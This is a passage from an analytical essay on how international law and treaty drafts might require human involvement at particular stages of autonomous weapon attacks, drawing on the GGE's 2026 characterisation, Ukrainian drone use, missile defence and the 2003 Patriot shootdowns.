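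Alan Schuller, a military lawyer, takes a more permissive position in *At the Crossroads of Control* (2017). In his view, humans must never in effect hand the decision to kill to a computer, but they can keep that decision through programming alone. He argues that the law requires them to be able to reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL, but not to do anything shortly before the strike. Under that test, the truck-hunting munition could be lawful with nobody involved after launch, if its behaviour on that road were predictable enough. Schuller's test addresses the risk of unlawful strikes more directly than a stage requirement does, but it is harder to check. People can disagree about how predictable a weapon must be, whereas they can usually find out whether an operator picked the truck.

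Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a similar scheme for engineers in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). It divides a task into four stages and rates how far a machine automates each one. A hypothetical drone might score 9 for gathering information, 7 for analysing it, 3 for choosing a target and 5 for firing. A single label such as "semi-autonomous" would not distinguish this drone from one that scores 3 for gathering information and 9 for choosing targets.

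Armed forces have their own sequence for targets that turn up too late for the normal planning process: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Boyd's loop | Parasuraman and colleagues | F2T2EA | In the truck example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Information acquisition | Find | The camera picks up a vehicle |
| Orient | Information analysis | Fix, track | Someone or something locates it, works out what it is and follows it |
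| Decide | Decision selection | Target | Someone or something chooses it, checks the restrictions and matches a weapon to it |
| Act | Action implementation | Engage | The missile leaves the drone |
| Observe again | Information acquisition again | Assess | Someone or something checks what the missile hit |

The rows don't match exactly. Tracking, for example, is a kind of observation that continues while people analyse and decide. The military sequence also has a separate assessment step, which the other two treat as the start of a new cycle. That step could be a useful place to require a human. If a person had to assess each strike before the weapon could make another, one mistake could not lead a drone with six missiles to fire them all.

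### What it means to select a target

None of the three schemes has a stage called "target selection", although most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. In NATO's planned targeting process, target selection is a series of filters. The alliance's governing council decides which sets of targets planners may consider. Staff then identify candidates, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets that pass. Just before the strike, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one their superiors approved.

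An autonomous munition usually carries out only the last part of this process. Sari's example is the Harpy, which compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones and attacks when it finds a match. The match takes the place of the legal checks and approval in the planned process.

On a broad reading of "select", the people who chose the category and the machine that found an example of it selected the radar together, while on a narrow reading the machine selected it alone. The broad reading describes the process better, but in a treaty it would let a government say that its munition does not select targets without human intervention, because a human chose the category. In 2013, British ministers used this argument about setting parameters.

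The UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has tried to close that gap. Under its draft *Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon can still count as a LAWS when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

The delegates also argued over whether the definition of a LAWS should say "select and engage" targets or "identify, select and engage" them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists this among the most debated issues of the 2025 session. Adding "identify" narrows the definition, because a weapon must then perform three functions alone, rather than two, to meet it. If a person identified all the army trucks on a road, and the software chose one and attacked it, the longer definition might not cover the weapon. Reaching Critical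 Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair put "identify" back in the December draft.

Much of the disagreement becomes clearer if we separate three things a commander can choose. She can choose a category, such as army trucks on this road this afternoon; a group, such as the six trucks her reconnaissance drone has followed since they left a barracks at noon; or an individual object, such as the third truck in that column.

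Suppose a farmer in a similar truck turns on to the road. If the commander chose a category of target, the munition may include the farmer's truck without anyone having decided that it should. If she chose the six trucks, his is not a target, though the munition might mistake it for one of the six if it loses track of the column. The software may also select which of the six to hit first. The order matters less than which trucks are in the group, but it can matter a great deal if one of them is passing a clinic.

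### The GGE's 2026 characterisation

The GGE adopted its final report on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts the characterisation of LAWS among the report's positive elements. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the characterisation as covering systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and no intervention from a human operator. The characterisation establishes which weapons the rest of the report covers, but does not ban them or require a human at any stage. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the whole report is non-binding.

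The text also excludes a system from the characterisation when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Before the group adopted the report, its chair stated for the record what "specific group of targets" means, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The personnel must themselves have determined the group of targets, for example by identifying a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if they choose only a category or class and the system determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage.

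Norway gave examples of specific targets and groups a few days earlier, in the debate that the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out each tank. But three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, because being an enemy fighter is only a shared trait. Norway's delegate thought that the members of a group must be together in space and time.

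On these readings, the commander's munition is a LAWS if she sends it after army trucks in general, but not if she sends it after the six trucks from the barracks. This fits poorly with the rest of the characterisation, because the chair said that what matters is what a system can do, and the munition has the same capabilities in both cases. The exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack. An inspector therefore couldn't classify such weapons by examining them in a warehouse, but the exclusion suits a stage requirement, which is also about who made the choice.

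Another drawback of the words "capable of" is that they could cover many weapons that nobody designed to be lethal. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* points out that a weapon designed to attack only objects can still kill people, for example if debris falls on houses.

Norway's debate was partly about timing. The draft would have applied the exclusion only if the personnel had also determined "the moment of engagement". Israel wanted to delete this condition because it thought the essential question was who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that choice. Norway and several other states preferred to refer to the circumstances of the engagement, and the United States preferred to refer to the timing of the attack. Singapore objected that nobody can determine the circumstances of a future strike, only anticipate them. China feared that referring to the moment of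 engagement would turn many older weapons into LAWS, since the operator of a weapon triggered by its target cannot know that moment in advance.

The delegates were in effect arguing about whether a stage requirement needs a time limit. In Israel's view, a commander who picks out six trucks on Monday has made the critical judgement, even if the munition doesn't reach them until Thursday. The understanding the chair read out specifies who must determine the group but not when.

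Under Sari's reading of existing law, a choice at launch would be insufficient in many cases. The ICRC holds that the user must complete the legal assessment before activating the weapon. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, and so continues until somebody or something has identified it. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which individual person or object is the target. A commander who has chosen only a category of target can do some of this before launch, but she cannot establish which truck, for example, the munition will attack. If Sari is right, either a person must take part after launch or the machine must do some of the verifying. The ICRC would reject the second option, because it says people may never delegate legal assessments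 to a machine.

### One drone under four rules

An invented example shows how much depends on which stage requires a human. A drone with two missiles is tracking three trucks, and its software has labelled all of them as military. Truck A is carrying soldiers through open country. Truck B is carrying farm workers whose long tools look like rifles. Truck C is carrying soldiers but has parked outside a clinic. The software ranks C as the first target because a parked truck is the easiest to hit.

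**If a human is required only at the orient stage**, an operator studies the video and corrects the labels, marking trucks A and C as military and B as civilian. The software then chooses a target and fires. The farm workers are safe, but the missile hits truck C beside the clinic. The operator saw the clinic, but the controls only let them mark each truck as military or civilian. The designers could add a way to mark the clinic as off limits, but the operator would then also be making part of the decision.

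Suppose a human is required only at the decide stage. The software handles the sensing and labelling, and shows the operator three identical red symbols on a map. The operator makes a real choice, picking B because it is farthest from the clinic, but the software has labelled B incorrectly. The software is then allowed to fire whenever it gets a clear shot, which happens twelve minutes later, when B has reached a crowded market.

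If a human is required only at the act stage, the software picks C and requests permission to fire. If the picture is wide enough to show the clinic behind the truck, the operator refuses, and the rule prevents a terrible strike. But the operator can't tell the drone to attack A instead. The software may propose B next, and a blurry close-up of men with long objects might persuade the operator to approve.

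When a human is required at both the decide and act stages, the operator picks truck A from the live video and must confirm the choice just before the missile launches. By then A has stopped to pick up some children, so the operator calls off the strike. The first check lets the operator compare the trucks, and the second lets them cancel a choice that was good when they made it but no longer is. If both screens had shown only red symbols, though, the operator could have mistakenly picked B and then confirmed it.

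Requiring a human at the act stage also largely replaces a time limit, because the last human decision then comes only one missile flight time before impact. A time limit is much more necessary under the decide-only rule, since nothing else stops the software from waiting twelve minutes or twelve hours to strike. However, adding the act stage has a military disadvantage, because the drone then needs a working communications link at the moment of every strike.

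### Do the stages hold up?

The stages overlap in time, and small loops run inside larger ones. A drone keeps observing while it decides, and each course correction is its own loop. Parasuraman and colleagues called their four-stage model a gross oversimplification. Marra and McNeil repeat this point and accept that it may be impossible to divide regulation perfectly by stage.

In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) takes the point further with the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only on the loop if it means keeping a safe distance. An army could exploit this by defining the loop so broadly that a human is always somewhere inside it.

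The rule can avoid some of this trouble by working backwards from the strike. A strike happens at a particular time and place, so investigators can ask who released the weapon and who chose the target, however many smaller loops were running. This works well for the act stage and fairly well for the decide stage, but badly for the orient stage, because people often come to understand a scene gradually and one piece of analysis may feed into dozens of decisions.

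It also helps to write the rule in terms of tasks, because writers use the labels "selection" and "engagement" differently. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, describes selection as seeing and identifying an object, and engagement as deciding whether it is a viable target. Sari would count that decision as part of selection. If a treaty required human control over "engagement", a person would therefore have to judge whether the object is a viable target under the first definition, but do little more than fire the weapon under Sari's. Wording such as "a person must choose the individual object" is clumsier but harder to misread.

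Another difficulty is that Boyd's model was built for speed. In it, a human who stops to think is a delay, and the model does not specify who should be accountable for the result. Boyd was a fighter pilot who wanted to explain why some pilots won dogfights. He concluded that they threw their opponents off balance by making faster and more accurate decisions. Military thinkers kept this emphasis on speed. HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025) traces how Boyd's ideas shaped later plans to link sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could decide faster than their enemies.

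Regulators can use the list of tasks without adopting Boyd's goal. Parasuraman and colleagues have almost the same list, and theirs doesn't involve an opponent. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't depend on Boyd either, since DiNapoli finds it in a 1965 report for NASA about artificial intelligence. A separate rule has to assign responsibility by naming the person who must perform the task.

But the emphasis on speed suggests how armies might respond to a stage requirement. Marra and McNeil quote a 2009 plan in which the US Air Force expected drones to "rapidly compress" the loop while humans moved from being in it to monitoring it. An army under the same pressure could keep a human at the required stage but allow them only two seconds. DiNapoli complains that the loop contains no standard for the quality of human involvement, so even a person who only rubber-stamps the machine's choices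 counts as being in it. A stage requirement has the same defect unless it adds conditions. DiNapoli cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who would require a trained and well-informed person with enough time to deliberate.

The hardest objection to answer is that automated early stages can determine the outcome before the human acts. The operator who chose truck B had full authority but was working from a false label. Software can also steer a choice without making outright errors, by listing targets in a certain order or leaving some out. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, because even a sceptical operator can't consider a truck that never appears on the screen.

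DiNapoli gives the example of the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Steering control had shifted from one station to another without the crew realising it. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board also found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely. A rule requiring a human to steer would have made no difference, because humans were already trying to steer.

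One remedy is to give the person at the decide stage access to the earlier stages. The operator could have a right to see the original video as well as the label, along with the candidates that the software rejected. In the example, this might have saved the farm workers. But reviewing this material takes time, and the operator can't review all of it. If the software has searched ten thousand hours of video to find three trucks, nobody can repeat the search before the trucks drive away.

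DiNapoli would go further and drop the concept of the loop altogether. He wants the US Department of Defense to assess people and machines together as one system, from design and testing through to use, with meaningful human control as the standard. This would cover the designers, whom a rule about the operator leaves out. Armies should test labels and screens as carefully as they test missiles. But replacing stage requirements with this approach would give up their main advantage, which is that it is much easier to establish whether an operator chose truck B than whether the operator, the programmers and the software had enough control between them.

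## Human selection or human approval of the strike: what deployed weapons show

In Ukraine, drone pilots routinely choose a target on a video screen and then let software fly the last stretch. In air and missile defence, a machine usually finds and selects incoming missiles, and a person can approve or stop the shot. Other weapons have no contact with anyone after launch. Armies already use all of these, so their record can show what the human adds in each case and how long before the strike a person made the last decision.

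### A person picks the target and the drone finishes the attack

Most of these Ukrainian drones are FPV (first-person-view) drones, cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video and crashes into the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the US think tank CSIS, describes an attack with the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system. The pilot unlocks the targeting function with a PIN and flies the drone towards the target area, while the screen shows how badly the enemy is jamming the radio link. If the link gets too weak, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. After that the drone steers itself, but while the link lasts the pilot can still adjust where it hits, for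 example to aim for a thinner part of a tank's armour.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) follows one such attack near the village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses, and jammers had already stopped two attacks with ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee, a drone that can finish an attack alone. After his navigator checked the camera picture against a digital map and agreed they had the right building, Lipa flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but carried on and hit an outside wall.

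Two people had chosen that building, so the attack would satisfy a rule that a human must select the target. But they had not seen who was inside, and it remained unclear whether the strike hurt any soldiers. Requiring a person to choose the individual target doesn't guarantee that they know much about it.

Jamming is the main reason for handing control to the drone. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within about 200 to 300 metres, where a pilot most needs to steer. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. The control link can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck travelling at 80 km/h moves 44 to 67 metres. A drone that has locked on to its target from farther away avoids most of these problems.

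Pilots told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. The study puts the success rate with automated guidance at 70 to 80%. That estimate comes from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not controlled tests, so it deserves some caution. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its TFL-1 module produces two to four times as many hits, a more modest gain, and Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data for it. RBC-Ukraine reports that all of the first ten test launches hit their targets, but a drone with a 90% hit rate would hit ten out of ten about a third of the time.

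Technicians who work with these weapons told the New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. The evidence that the drones keep going without a signal is stronger. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed of one doing so, and the footage comes from a Russian intercept rather than a vendor.

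### How long the drone flies alone

Manufacturers advertise the distance from which a drone can lock on to a target. DroneXL (2026) gives a lock-on range of up to 1,000 metres for the Kolibri 10 Advance, a drone with a TFL-1 module that Ukrainian forces could order by July 2026. The New York Times reports that the range of the Underdog, a module made by NORDA Dynamics, increased from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers 400 metres in 14 seconds, 1,000 metres in 36 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72 seconds.

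Bombs can take even less time. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine gives its heavy bombers precision without single Western guidance kit* (2026) describes the FireFly, a module that steers a bomb after the operator has locked onto the target and released the bomb. The developers say it works from heights of 200 to 500 metres. Without air resistance, a bomb would fall that far in six to ten seconds.

These times assume the target stays put. The Kolibri's makers say it can attack a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. If a truck is driving towards the drone at that speed, they close a gap of 1,000 metres in 20 seconds. If the truck is driving away, the drone gains on it by only 20 km/h and needs three minutes to reach it, during which the truck travels four kilometres and may well reach a village. Because a cap on the locking distance doesn't limit the time, the rule would have to limit the time directly and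 require the drone to break off a chase that lasts too long.

While the link works, the pilot can call off the attack very late. In a field test that the New York Times watched, a pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car, let it dive almost to the windscreen, then took back control and steered away. At Borysivka, the crew would have been unable to call off the attack once the signal failed.

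### When choosing turns into approving

Whether a pilot selects a target or approves one depends partly on what the screen shows, and the drone and explosive could be identical in both cases. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit called ZIR, which automatically detects objects including infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks, and locks on from a kilometre away. A pilot who searches a road and marks one of three trucks has selected the target. If the software draws a box round that truck and the pilot accepts, the pilot has approved a proposal and may never have looked at the other two.

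The Fourth Law calls its current product Level 1 autonomy because the operator designates every target. Its founder told CSIS that the company plans to add functions until a pilot need only launch the drone and mark a point on the map. A rule that a person must "start the attack" would allow both products, while a rule that a person must choose the individual object would allow only the current one.

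### A machine picks the target and a person can stop it

The best-known weapons of this kind protect people from missiles and shells. They include ships' close-in guns and active protection systems, which intercept projectiles aimed at a vehicle. *Warfare* describes how Israel's Iron Dome identifies an object by radar and uses details such as its direction and speed to decide whether to attack it. Humans may be able to control such a system, but they monitor and react far more slowly than it does.

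Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second appears on a ship's radar nine kilometres away. The crew has 30 seconds. An officer can use most of that time to check whether a friendly aircraft is due from the same direction, and then set the gun to automatic. If the gun opens fire at 1,500 metres, the missile is five seconds away, and nobody can review each burst. (These numbers are invented, but the squeeze they illustrate is real.)

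If a ship's defensive gun needs an officer's approval to fire and the officer freezes, the incoming missile hits the ship. A gun that fires unless somebody vetoes it would still defend the ship, but it would endanger a friendly jet on the same course as the missile. With so many lives at stake on board, it is reasonable to let the gun fire by default.

That reasoning doesn't apply to the truck-hunting munition. If the commander doesn't answer in time and the munition doesn't strike, a truck gets away. That can matter a good deal in a war, but it rarely puts her life in immediate danger. Missile defence is therefore a weak precedent for offensive weapons that fire unless somebody stops them.

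Selecting incoming missiles is also easier to leave to a machine because one is legally much like another. An incoming missile isn't civilian property and won't become so before it is intercepted. The crew can therefore make the important judgements in advance, about the category of target and about who else is nearby. Trucks differ in ways that determine whether an attack is lawful, such as whether they belong to an army or a farmer, so somebody has to look at the particular truck.

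The ICRC says that armies generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and that most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC adds that these conditions don't work equally well everywhere, and that armies are already using the weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations.

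A power to intervene may also go unused. Holland Michel argues that a kill switch nobody will ever touch isn't meaningful control. He suggests that a weapon's interface could make users check other sources for civilians near a target before they can approve an attack. A drone crew watching a parked truck could make that check, but a ship's officer with five seconds to decide could not. Operators of air defences have approved mistaken shots even when they had more time.

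### Nobody takes part after launch

A weapon that selects its own target after launch can still be under fairly tight control if it can search only briefly and over a small area. In Scharre's comparison, the HARM missile meets this condition, but the Harpy does not because it can loiter for hours.

Some shells search even less ground than a HARM. These sensor-fused munitions, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons, scan the ground below them and fire at an object that matches their settings. The ICRC gives no search times or areas for them, so the figures in this example are invented. An artillery crew fires a shell at a column of tanks that a drone is watching. The shell takes a minute to arrive, then spends ten seconds searching a circle 200 metres across, or about 0.03 square kilometres. The software picks the tank, but it can hardly pick anything except the vehicles the crew aimed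 at, and it does so at most 70 seconds after the crew fires.

The Harpy's user, by contrast, may have decided to attack radars anywhere in a region two and a half hours before the strike. The type of target reduces some of the risk, because a military radar can be identified by its signal and few civilian objects emit a similar one. But the signal doesn't show whether anyone has taken shelter next to the radar since the launch.

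For much of the war in Ukraine, fully independent drones were only planned. In December 2025, the New York Times knew of no drone there that automated every step of a mission. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (June 2026), Valle still described the drones as manually flown to their targets and doubted that armies would want full autonomy.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe the drone picked its own target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. It was flying in a group of about six drones, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside them, investigators found small civilian Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each. One was unencrypted, so they could examine images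 of the terrain along the route and code showing what kinds of object the software had been trained to attack.

On this account, an operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where software was supposed to choose the final target, probably a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a neighbouring building and exploded before reaching its target.

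The evidence is good but not conclusive. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can follow a programmed route without choosing anything. The code is stronger evidence, but its analysts belong to one side in the war, and the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, if the findings are correct. Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said tests were under way in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.

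It is hard to say whether a human selected the target in Zaporizhzhia. A defender of the strike could say that the operator chose a specific petrol station and the software only chose where to hit it, much as a Ukrainian pilot aims for the thin armour on a tank. A critic could say that the operator only chose where to search, and that the software chose the propane tank. It would help to know whether the drone would have attacked propane in the yard next door if there had been none at the station. If so, the operator chose only an area and a type of target.

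A 20-minute time limit might not have prevented the strike either. Rzeczpospolita puts the city between ten and twenty kilometres from the front, and at an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers 20 kilometres in 12 minutes. The ICRC's proposal that autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature would have ruled out the mission before launch, since a petrol station is not military by nature. Because the drone had no antenna, nobody could have fulfilled the duty to call off the attack if civilians appeared at the pumps.

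### Comparing weapons by the age of the last decision

A rule can combine a time limit with a stage requirement by measuring the time from when a person makes the required decision to when the weapon hits something. The table below orders the examples roughly by that time. "Calculated" marks the estimates above, which assume a drone speed of 100 km/h or free fall.

| Weapon | Human role | Target type | Area searched after the last decision | Time since the last decision | Basis |
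|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireFly guided bomb | Locks the target and releases the bomb | Not specified | None; falls 200–500 m | 6–10 seconds (calculated) | Manufacturer's claim for the height, via Euromaidan Press |
| Kolibri 10 Advance | Picks the target on video | Includes vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h | None; locks on from up to 1,000 m | 20 seconds to 3 minutes (calculated) | Manufacturer's claim for distance and target speed, via DroneXL |
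| Drone with an Underdog module | Picks the target on video | Includes artillery, trucks and radars | None; locks on from up to 2,000 m | 72 seconds for a parked target (calculated) | Distance reported by The New York Times; hits listed by the manufacturer |
| HARM missile | Fires at a known or likely radar | Radars | A narrow field of view | Up to about 4.5 minutes | Scharre |
| Harpy | Launches it to search for radars | Radars | A wide area; no figure | Up to more than 2.5 hours | Scharre |
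| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | Programs the destination | Propane tanks, probably | Around one petrol station; no figure | The whole flight; no figure | Ukrainian investigators, via Meduza |
| Close-in guns and active protection systems | Activates and supervises them, and can cancel an attack | Missiles and other projectiles | No figure | Depends on when someone switched on the automatic mode; no figure | ICRC |

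The HARM and the Harpy would get the same label under the usual loop terms, because a human is out of the loop for both once they are flying, but their times by this measure differ by more than two hours. The times for the Kolibri and the HARM are fairly close even though the two get different labels, because a long Kolibri chase lasts nearly as long as the HARM's whole flight.

The ship's gun is harder to classify because the age of the last human decision depends on when the crew switched it to automatic. If an officer does so after an enemy missile appears, the decision is about 30 seconds old when the gun hits the missile. If the crew did so six hours earlier, the decision is six hours old, even if a sailor has watched the screen the whole time, because watching without acting doesn't count as a new decision. Judged only by the age of the decision, the gun then looks worse than the Harpy.

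Facts also go out of date at very different speeds. Suppose the commander looks at live video at noon, picks out one truck full of soldiers, and gives the munition a picture of it. The munition loses the truck in a wood. By three o'clock, the soldiers have returned the truck to the farmer they took it from, and his children are in the back. The munition then finds the truck, correctly identifies it as the one the commander chose, and hits it.

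When the ship's gun operates on the open sea, with no other vessels for miles, it selects which missile to shoot down within a few seconds, and almost everything in that target category is lawful to attack. No human selected the missile, but the crew's judgement was far more likely to be right at the moment of firing than the commander's was about her truck. A rule based only on who selected the target would wrongly rank the commander's strike above the crew's.

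A short time between the human decision and the strike isn't enough either. On a street where a civilian arrives every minute on average, there is a 45% chance that at least one will arrive during a drone's 36-second final approach. This is a reason to let the pilot abort for as long as possible.

For weapons that hunt vehicles, the two refinements combine into a rule that a person must choose the individual object no more than *T* minutes before impact. If *T* were three minutes, a pilot could still lock on to a fleeing truck from a kilometre away, but nobody could load a photograph into the munition and let it search for hours. For a ship's gun, the required decision could be to switch on the automatic mode against missiles in a defined area, and *T* could be longer if the sea is empty.

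### When there is no link, or no time

Military planners have a serious objection to any rule that requires human approval. An enemy can jam the communications link so that no approval gets through, or fire too many missiles at once for anyone to approve each defensive shot. A military that waits for approval in those conditions will lose its drones or ships.

Saturation, when more missiles arrive than an officer can judge in time, is the harder problem. Suppose twelve missiles approach the ship, the crew has 30 seconds, and an officer needs five seconds to judge each one. The officer can approve only six shots, and the other six missiles get through. Training would not solve this if the attack were large enough.

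The officer could instead approve all twelve tracks as a group, or allow the gun to fire for the next minute at anything low, fast and coming from the north, without approving each shot or handing over every decision. This approval would expire, and it would cover a specific attack that the officer can see on the radar. The gun could still hit a friendly jet that flies into the same patch of sky, so the limits have to exclude known flight paths. The saturation objection therefore rules out requiring approval for each shot, but a rule could still require someone to approve a bounded response to an attack.

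The argument is also much weaker for attackers. An army that attacks with two hundred munitions has usually chosen when to attack and how many to send. If it doesn't have enough people to select the targets, it can send fewer at a time. That gives up some military advantage, perhaps a large one if surprise depends on hitting everything at once.

Ukrainian drones deal with jamming while a human still selects the target, which weakens the jamming objection. If the pilot locks on to a truck from 1,000 metres and a jammer blocks the link within 300 metres of it, the drone flies 700 metres with a working link. At 100 km/h, the pilot has about 25 seconds to call off the attack, and nobody can call it off in the final 11 seconds.

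Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. The CEO of The Fourth Law claims in EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* that cable is scarce, and that autonomous drones are cheaper and fly farther. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells the alternative, but a drone clearly can't trail a cable for hundreds of kilometres.

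The objection is strongest for long-range attacks. CSIS describes a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along Russia's border, which Ukrainian long-range drones cross on preplanned routes, sometimes with more than 1,000 waypoints. A pilot can't watch from just outside a jammed area that wide. Even so, DroneXL reports that Ukraine deliberately has humans select long-range targets, because the drones spend hours over areas where civilians live. The selection may then be hours old at impact. This is more tolerable for a military factory than for a truck, because the factory will still be there, although the people around it may have changed.

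An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also doubts that operators will disappear soon. He warns that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres on its own, a system error could turn it into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He would have the operator bring the drone to the target area first, then let it search on its own if the link fails. This would greatly shorten the unsupervised flight, but the machine would still select the target in the final search.

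Supporters of limits reply that a restriction set before launch needs no communications link. A timer keeps running under jamming, and software can be programmed not to attack trucks even when the weapon has lost contact with its operator. This is largely right, so jamming can't justify a weapon with no limits, even where it prevents a human from approving the strike.

Area limits are less reliable than time limits, because the drone has to determine its position and jammers often block satellite navigation too. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, a developer describes a drone that can recognise landmarks such as crossroads to update its position, and then either return home or fly on through the jamming. Over fields or snow with few landmarks, such a drone could drift out of its permitted area without detecting the error. A time limit doesn't depend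 on the drone's position, so an army that expects jamming should rely more on the time limit and leave a margin around the area.

Preset limits also can't respond to anything new. A timer that stops a munition from attacking after 20 minutes won't protect a school bus that arrives in the fourth minute. If the link is down, no one can look at what the munition is about to attack, so the limits for a busy road have to be much tighter. On some roads no useful limit will be tight enough, and the commander shouldn't launch.

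Jamming can also lengthen the time between a commander's decision and the strike. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* reports that some jammed drones keep flying, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. One Ukrainian unit exploits this by switching its jammer on and off, so that a drone flies back and forth until it runs out of fuel. Suppose the truck-hunting munition is caught this way for 40 minutes, then escapes with the same permission to attack that it had at launch. If the timer ran from the commander's last decision, a 20-minute permission would already have expired, which is another reason to count paused time.

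## How well people perform at the required stage

Requiring a person to approve each strike helps only if that person can tell a good strike from a bad one in the time available. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system could stop a shot, but within two weeks their batteries brought down two friendly jets and killed three airmen.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

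Patriot's radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them and shows them to the crew as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly jets and enemy missiles share the sky, so it is more likely to mistake one for the other.

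In March 2003, Patriot software classified a British Tornado jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radars, so the crew had reason to think they were its target. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) quote the British Ministry of Defence's finding that the crew had about a minute to decide. A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision.

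The British inquiry found fault on both the American and British sides. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on models used worldwide, although the crew only needed to worry about Iraq's. The inquiry also faulted the crew's training, the system for telling friend from foe, and the state of the Tornado's transponder. It noted that the US Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the Patriot system.

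After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until a person switched them to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, one fired as soon as it could and destroyed a US Navy F-18. The director had taken the step the safeguard required, but either didn't know or had forgotten that this step was the decision to fire.

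An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the friend-or-foe system, which had performed badly in many exercises.

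Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the review of what went wrong. A general had asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, hadn't prepared its crews to oversee it, and hadn't accepted that supervising an automated weapon is a different job from operating one by hand.

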